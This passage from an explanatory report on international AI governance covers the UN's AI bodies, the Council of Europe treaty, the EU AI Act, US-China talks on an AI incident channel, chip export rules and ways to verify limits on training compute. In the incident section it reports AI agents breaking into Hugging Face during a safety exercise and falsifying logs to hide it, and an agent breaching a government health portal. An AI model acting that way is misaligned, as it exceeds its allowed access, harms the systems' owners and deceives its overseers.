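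The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Around 100 experts worked on it, and the full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. By design, the report makes no policy recommendations. The United States supported the first edition but not the second.

### The United Nations and the hundred absent states

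In 2024 a United Nations advisory body looked at seven prominent international initiatives on AI. Only seven states, the members of the G7, had joined all of them. Chesterman, the body's principal researcher, writes that "fully a hundred" states had joined none, though the body's own figure was 118, or about three in five UN members. The count excluded the UN's own work, such as the UNESCO recommendation that 193 states had adopted. These states had therefore taken part in some international work on AI, but not in the groups where the countries with the most AI were writing the principles.

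The UN responded by creating two bodies that any member can take part in, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the subject once a year. Neither can make rules. Member states agreed to the idea in September 2024, though Chesterman recalls that they had "no appetite and even less money" for anything more ambitious. The panel first convened in July 2026 and is meant to summarize the evidence each year, which may inform policy but may not prescribe any. The Dialogue first met in Geneva the same month, and the two governments that chair it produce a summary of the discussion.

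The United States opposed even this panel. When the General Assembly approved its members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had told the Security Council that his government rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. Under President Biden, the United States had sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote in March 2024.

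China, by contrast, wants the UN to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. It is also building its own group of partners. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. China currently gives up very little by supporting the UN, because nobody there is proposing to inspect Chinese laboratories.

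### One treaty and one bloc's law

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members that is separate from the EU, wrote the first international treaty on AI. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Countries outside Europe may join, and the United States signed on the first day. Parties must keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use.

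The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. That is far fewer than the 60 ratifications the High Seas Treaty needed. But a year after the AI treaty opened for signature, it had more than a dozen signatures and no ratifications, so it was not yet binding on anyone.

The convention's terms are also fairly weak. Government bodies have to follow it, but each party can decide whether to apply the same duties to private companies or deal with them in some other way. Parties don't have to apply it to national security work, and it doesn't cover national defence. Because of these exemptions, it wouldn't slow an arms race even if every country ratified it, though it could help someone whom a public agency's algorithm has treated unfairly.

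The EU AI Act is much stronger. The European Commission proposed it in 2021 and the EU adopted it three years later. Since August 2025, companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The developer of such a model must test it for serious dangers, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. From August 2026 the Commission can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

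These duties also apply to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe. The EU is using access to its market as leverage, as American aviation officials do when they downgrade another country's regulator. Because the Commission has the right to examine a model, these rules are the closest thing to level three in AI, although the inspectors work for one bloc rather than an international body.

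A company can avoid the EU's AI Act by staying out of Europe, and the Act doesn't cover AI made solely for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU has also postponed the rules on "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, until December 2027 and August 2028.

### How Washington and Beijing started talking again

American and Chinese officials held one formal meeting on AI under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the talks lapsed afterward.

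Trump and Xi revived US-China talks on artificial intelligence at their Beijing summit in May 2026. The following week, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials hoped to meet before Xi's visit to Washington.

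American and Chinese officials met between 20 and 23 September, in New York and Washington, alongside trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also run the trade negotiations, led the two sides. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, citing China's commerce ministry, counts this as the first session of their AI dialogue. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

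One advantage of having the trade negotiators handle AI is that their channel is comparatively frequent and stable, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai written after the May summit. But according to the same analysis, this arrangement will probably pull the talks towards trade matters such as export controls. The AI dialogue could also suffer if the trade relationship does, and the current truce on tariffs runs only until 10 January 2027.

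Before meeting President Xi on 24 and 25 September, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. But Xi said at the White House that AI must always be under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

Each government then published its own account of what they had agreed. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese account as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reports the points in the American account.

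| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | Not mentioned |

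Asked about the last point, Beijing said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. This does not mean that Beijing has adopted the wording. The difference in wording is probably harmless, since the White House seems to use "super intelligence" for AI in general. But researchers normally use the word for a system far more capable than any human, so a government that wanted to keep quiet about an embarrassing accident could argue that no such system was involved.

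The governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. A Chinese spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance. Kratsios wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States has also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI.

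### What counts as an incident?

Neither account defines "incident". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it's unclear what each side would tell the other after one.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several specialists' views on which incidents the channel might handle. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent (a system that acts on its own) accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks, and thinks anything that affects nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

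The suggested triggers would apply differently to incidents that have already happened. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Triolo's trigger would probably cover this. Chan's might not, because the attack did not disable a hospital. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A trigger limited to incidents in the United States and China would miss that breach, although China would presumably want to know about it.

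Triolo also points out that a government can only share incidents it knows about. Both countries would first need rules requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents to their own government, and then a shared threshold for telling the other country. The EU's AI Act already defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. American and Chinese officials could borrow that list, but they would need to change it, because it might not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which was the kind of event that one government might mistake for an attack by the other.

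Some people compare the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline worked without any definition of an emergency, and only in 1971 did the superpowers agree which nuclear accidents each had to report. Going by that precedent, a channel can be useful even if the two sides haven't defined an emergency. But the American and Chinese presidents may learn of a runaway AI agent from a company or the victim, whereas the leaders in 1963 could expect to know about their own missiles.

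Bessent has said that later sessions could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons skills to non-state groups. The spread of weapons skills is a promising subject because the great powers have agreed on a similar issue before, in the Security Council's resolution on keeping weapons from terrorists.

### Chip controls and the Shenzhen meeting

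On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again, the US Commerce Department issued a new rule on AI chips. American law already restricted which chips suppliers could ship to China, but Chinese companies could rent the restricted chips in other countries and use them over the internet.

Under the new rule, anyone who supplies the chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or some 20 other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 chip does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 15,800 units.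 The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, close to the 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

A cluster of 750 H100s is small by the standards of leading developers. Running at 40 percent of its peak speed, it would need about 13 months to reach the 10^25 calculations at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A Chinese company could in principle rent just under the rental threshold from each of several unconnected data centres. This would be awkward for training one large model, but it might work well enough for running many copies of a finished one.

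Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers middlemen who train models for Chinese companies. If a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the supplier has to assume that the rule applies. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, though American companies that file monthly reports are exempt. None of those five governments had a vote on the rule. The United States had warned in September against a "globalist scheme of control" over AI, but in November it told data centres in Malaysia to check who owned their customers.

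The Commerce Department says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule. So Bessent's department both leads the safety talks with China and helped design the restrictions on it. The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific economic summit.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for their third meeting of the year, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug and much praise. Officials had planned the next session of the AI dialogue for around the same time. The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans "should always be involved" in any military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions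 should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

If both governments mean it, this goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the first half of Bessent's sentence applies to any military decision and the second only to major ones, so a drone that picks its own target would break the first and perhaps not the second. "Involved" is also vague, since it covers an officer who approves a list of 200 targets in ten minutes. And his statement is only one side's description in a television interview, so nobody could hold China to it as they could to a signed text.

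A UN group of experts has met since 2017 to discuss autonomous weapons but has still not settled what "meaningful human control" means. Chesterman observes that governments have tended to become less willing to accept even non-binding commitments as they become better able to build the weapons. An understanding between the two strongest military powers would be an exception, if it holds.

Bessent insisted that competition wouldn't affect the agreement. In the same interview he said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy. Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the main unresolved issue was tariffs.

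### Is this progress?

Supporters can point out that only four months passed between the promise of a dialogue in Beijing and the first session. Most of the treaties in the record took years to get from a proposal to a text, and China and the United States are rivals that were in the middle of a trade dispute. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the working-level talks as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before anything goes wrong. Chatham House's study of crises supports the same conclusion.

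Critics can still call these commitments weak. Neither country has agreed to refrain from building any model, to cap computing power, or to let the other inspect anything. (Whether anyone could verify such a limit is a separate and largely technical question.) The September summit produced no formal agreement on AI. Promises at level one are also the easiest to drop, and the United States went from sponsoring a UN resolution on AI to voting against a UN panel in under two years.

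The critics are right about what exists, and the supporters may be right about what it could lead to. The governments moved fast by leaving out everything that would have needed negotiation, so their speed is less impressive than it looks. A fairer test will come when one of them has an accident that the other doesn't know about. If that government uses the channel to disclose the accident, the channel is worth much more than its one-sentence description suggests. It will have added little to what an ambassador could do if the first message is a complaint about someone else's agents.

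### Who is "we"?

Some of the loudest calls for restraint have come from AI companies. In 2023, in the same statement that proposed an international inspectorate, OpenAI's founders suggested an agreement to limit how much the most advanced AI could improve each year. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic promised to bring in outside evaluators unilaterally. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and said OpenAI would match the promise. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down.

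The companies face the same competitive problem as the states. A company that slows down alone lets its competitors take the lead, and several that agree to slow down together could face legal trouble under competition law unless a government protects them. Their motives are also open to question, because a rule that froze every company's position would benefit the leaders. But they have offered to accept evaluators, which places some burden on them.

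Trump responded by rejecting new guardrails. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it. So no government yet backs the coordination on pace that Amodei asked for.

In *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people are too pessimistic about governing AI. He favors overlapping institutions that can experiment and learn from one another over a single blueprint, and he offers tools for judging whether they are effective, resilient and coherent. Chesterman, also a legal scholar, objects in a review of the book to its use of "we". Maas writes the word more than 400 times, as in what "we" should do about AI, but only a few governments and a handful of men who run companies could do it. They have different kinds of power and little reason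 to use it for the same purpose.

Chesterman's best evidence is the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, in which governments commit to bringing their digital laws into line with international law but only "call on" companies to respect it. Companies still decide what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards.

Maas answers that international human rights law also began with broad promises that required little, and it grew. He also thinks certain bans are gaining support, such as a ban on AI in nuclear command, and Bessent's account of Shenzhen fits that. Chesterman himself cites American chip controls as proof that states aren't powerless, but he notes how easily such power comes and goes. The Biden administration wrote a sweeping rule on the spread of AI chips in January 2025, the next administration declined to enforce it, and the November rule formally cancelled it.

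The November rule also suggests that the firms' power depends partly on what the US government chooses not to regulate. The government now claims the right to decide whether a Chinese company may rent 750 chips in a third country. It claims no such right over the far larger clusters on which American companies train their own models, where it relies on voluntary tests and a voluntary accord.

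## Could an agreement to limit AI be verified?

Inspectors could already check a promise to register every large data centre. Checking what the computers inside are doing would take equipment that nobody has finished building. Inspectors might also be unable to find a small site that a government wanted to hide.

Most proposals for verification focus on AI chips, because training a leading model takes large numbers of them and chips are easier to track than ideas. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, inspectors would have to confirm both that owners are using known data centres as they claim and that nobody has a hidden one.

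| Method | What it would show | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing chips through sales and trade records | Who bought them | Works now |
| Worldwide register of chips | Who should have them, and where | Proposed, with no big technical obstacle |
| Timing a chip's replies to a trusted server | Roughly where it is | Prototype |
| Satellite images and power records | Where the large data centres are | Works now for large sites |
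| Visits by inspectors | Whether the chips are really there | Works now |
| Secure meters built into chips | How much each chip has computed | Proposed |
| Devices attached to chips from outside | Whether activity matches the owner's account | Proposed |
| Rerunning parts of a training run | Whether the developer described it truthfully | Early research |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Any kind of violation | Works now, but unreliably |

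*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the furthest from ready.

### Counting the chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

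Chips already in use are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million, or 5 percent, would remain unaccounted for even after more work.

Somebody also has to check that registered chips stay at their registered locations. One way is to time how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. If it answers within two milliseconds, it can't be more than 300 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that engineers have tried a basic version on Nvidia's H100 chip and that Nvidia is developing its own. In March 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously passed a bill to require location checks on exported chips. But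 the method can't find a chip that is switched off, and a cheat might use unusually fast cables to make a distant chip seem closer.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send in particular chips, chosen at random, within a day or two. If a company had secretly sold 5 percent of its chips, a request for 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one it no longer had.

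Inspectors can also visit sites, but they need to do more than read labels. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly tried to fool inspectors by filling a site with dummy servers that carried copied labels and serial numbers. Inspectors could catch this trick by switching on some of the machines.

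Avellar and Grunewald designed these methods for American export controls, though they think the methods could also support a treaty. China would be very unlikely to let its chips report to American servers, so the two governments would need servers that both trusted.

### Finding the data centres

A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts (MW) of power. At that size it needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. With 1,000 chips, it can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a shipping container.

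Koopmanschap and Barten report that one researcher's image-sorting software found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. The sample was tiny and intelligence agencies may do better, but the test did not involve owners who were trying to hide their data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government might be able to hide a site with 10,000 chips if it tried, and that nobody could completely rule out a hidden site with 100,000.

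There are far more small data centres than large ones. A 2023 estimate put the number above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325, and the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000. Chemical weapons inspectors plan 241 industry visits a year. At that rate, they would need 1.5 to 5.5 years to visit each of the larger sites once, and at least 40 years to visit the rest.

### Checking what the chips are doing

An inspector who has found a data centre still has to find out what it is used for. Software can already recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic with about 95 percent accuracy, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who tries to disguise the training.

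Current chips count their own operations, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, and an owner could probably tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. Baker and colleagues doubt that such features would withstand a skilled attacker, noting that researchers found 55 flaws in similar security features from Intel and AMD in 2024.

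Governments could instead attach separate devices to existing chips to copy the data passing between the chips or measure their power use. Each side could examine the devices before installing them, but nobody has built suitable ones yet.

Developers could also save copies of a model at intervals during training and log the data used, so that inspectors could rerun a few randomly chosen segments and check whether the results matched the saved copies. This could show that the developer had described one training run truthfully. To rule out a second, secret run on the same chips, the inspector would have to account for how the chips were used the whole time.

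Such accounts would have the same weakness as the ones for plutonium. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of peak speed does about 1.2 × 10^27 calculations in a year. A 1 percent error in the accounts could therefore leave about 1.2 × 10^25 calculations unaccounted for, enough to train a model that the European Union would presume to pose systemic risk.

Any of these checks could expose trade secrets. One answer is "confidential computing", in which a chip runs a test that both sides have approved and reveals only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic. But both sides would have to trust the chip, whose designer and manufacturer may be in a rival country.

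People are the other source of evidence. A large AI project employs many people, and any of them could report a violation, as a defector did with the Soviet biological weapons programme. Whistleblower schemes and interviews need no new technology. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well they work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A government can also punish those who talk, and a small secret site would have few people who could report it.

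### How big is a forbidden training run?

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above a certain number of calculations. An H100 chip does up to 989 trillion calculations a second, so at 40 percent of that speed it does about 3.4 × 10^21 in 100 days. Dividing the treaty's limit by that figure gives the number of chips needed to reach the limit in 100 days. Each chip uses about one kilowatt, so the chips' total power use in kilowatts is about equal to their number.

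The last column repeats the estimate with algorithms improving at the rate Ho and colleagues cite, so that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold every two years.

| Calculations | H100s needed | Power | How visible the site is | When a model that takes 10^27 today would need only this much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 293,000 | 293 MW | Very hard to hide | Now |
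| 10^26 | 29,300 | 29 MW | Satellites would probably find it | In 2 years |
| 10^25 | 2,930 | 3 MW | Hard to tell from an ordinary building | In 4 years |
| 10^24 | 293 | 0.3 MW | Fits in three shipping containers | In 6 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals with specific limits, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 floating-point operations. The strictest limit would be by far the hardest to police, because a violator would need only about 300 chips to exceed it.

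A cheater could also use fewer chips for longer. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would take eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, by which time the model would be badly out of date. But it would reach 10^26 FLOP in under ten months.

A fixed limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve. After four years, a developer who stayed just under 10^27 calculations could train a model that would take 10^29 today. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that experts lower the limit whenever a new model matches an older one's performance with less computing. This would keep the limit effective, but after about three years at the rate in the table, a training run could break it using less than 10 MW. More efficient chips would make this happen sooner.

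Secure meters might arrive too late to help with this. If they took five and a half to eight years to develop and spread, a model that needs 293,000 chips today might by then need between 30 and 520, so older chips without meters would be enough. These figures assume that algorithms keep improving at the same rate, and nobody knows whether they will.

The most powerful models may stay visible for longer, because their developers keep using more computing. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes a possible training run of 2 × 10^29 calculations by 2030, which would use 5,000 MW, about as much as a city of a million people. He expects it to need the equivalent of tens of millions of H100 chips. That many H100s would use at least 10,000 MW, so his estimate must assume more efficient chips. Governments could probably verify an agreement that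 only slowed the leading developers, but it would be much harder to verify one that permanently prevented anyone from gaining a particular AI ability.

A limit on training runs also leaves loopholes. Ansari lists several, such as training a small model to copy a larger one, or using more computing power for each answer from a finished model.

### How chips compare with plutonium

Chips should be easier for an inspector to track than nuclear material because fewer companies are involved in making them. Belfield points out that each type of equipment on the main nuclear export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips are each done by only one to three companies. Large data centres are also easy to see.

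Most of the other differences make AI harder to control. A bomb needs about as much plutonium today as it did in 1945, while the number of chips needed to train a given model keeps falling. A trained model is also a computer file, so if somebody steals or publishes it, inspectors can't recover every copy. A person with a copy needs far fewer chips to use the model than its developer needed to train it.

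Developers are also learning to train models across several sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained fairly small models (up to 10 billion parameters) using computers on different continents linked by ordinary internet connections. If the same methods worked for much larger models, a developer could split the 293,000 chips among 30 sites and keep each site below 10 MW.

Most advanced chips have civilian uses, so a government can't treat a large order as a sign of bad intent. Research on better algorithms is even harder to monitor, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). Even if inspectors stopped known data centres from using a forbidden technique, people could still develop it on a small secret cluster.

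### An agency modelled on the nuclear one

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would develop gradually from the existing network of national AI institutes. It would start by testing models, then agree on safeguards, and later trial inspections of data centres. Only countries that accepted its safeguards could import advanced chips. Like the nuclear agency, it would also help its members benefit from the technology. Belfield thinks this could take years or decades.

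The idea gained political support in September 2026, when President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) counts 22 leaders from 20 countries among the first supporters. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), they asked UN members to work towards an institution that could set standards, facilitate verification and bring governments together when AI reaches certain levels of ability. The word "facilitate" leaves open whether the institution would employ inspectors.

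Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Stubb said he would prefer something similar within the UN but wanted to keep other options open, as DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale* reports. Secretary-General Guterres welcomed the call, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The initial signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but not those of the United States or China.

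cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* quotes an objection from the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the European Union and the United States could already hold AI companies liable under existing laws. He is probably right that this would be faster, but European and American courts have little power over a Chinese developer that does no business in either place.

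Other critics think the nuclear comparison is misleading. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collected the main objections. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI is a general-purpose technology. It is also digital, hard to detect, and changing quickly and unpredictably. Private companies develop most of it, and people disagree about how dangerous it is.

The objection about detection is overstated for the largest projects, but the objections about general use and speed are more serious. Inspectors would have to work in facilities that also serve ordinary businesses, and the International Atomic Energy Agency took five years from its founding to its first inspection. Hatz replies that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even though the two differ, because it can show which nuclear methods would not work for AI.

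The nuclear agency has also had an easier political task, because it checks very little in the countries that already have nuclear weapons. An AI agency that checked equally little in the leading AI countries would miss most of what happens in the United States and China, where the most advanced models come from. Belfield's proposal to offer chips in return for inspection would give the United States little reason to accept inspection, because it already controls much of the chip supply.

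### What governments could check soon

The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, an online tracker of international initiatives, lists none that covers compliance checks. Governments could start with promises that need little new equipment to verify.

| Promise | Main evidence | When governments could check it |
|---|---|---|
| To report serious incidents | Victims, company records, whistleblowers | Now, if the incident harmed an outsider |
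| To register data centres above 10 MW | Chip sales, satellite images, power records, visits | Within a year or two |
| To keep training at registered sites below a limit | Secure meters, attached devices, training records | Perhaps in the early 2030s |
| To keep a given ability out of everyone's hands | Very little, once a small site is enough | No known method |
| To stop research on better algorithms | Mostly whistleblowers and spies | No reliable method |

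Incident reports are easiest to check when an AI agent has broken into somebody else's computers, because the victim can come forward. An accident that stays inside a laboratory has no outside victim to report it. Baker and colleagues suggest that a government that promptly reports a company's violation was probably not involved in it, while one that says nothing may have been.

A register of large data centres wouldn't restrict anyone, so rivals might accept it before they accept any limit. It would make a later limit easier to check, because inspectors would know where most of the chips were at the start. The attached devices will probably take longest, but companies could begin testing them in their own data centres before there is a treaty.
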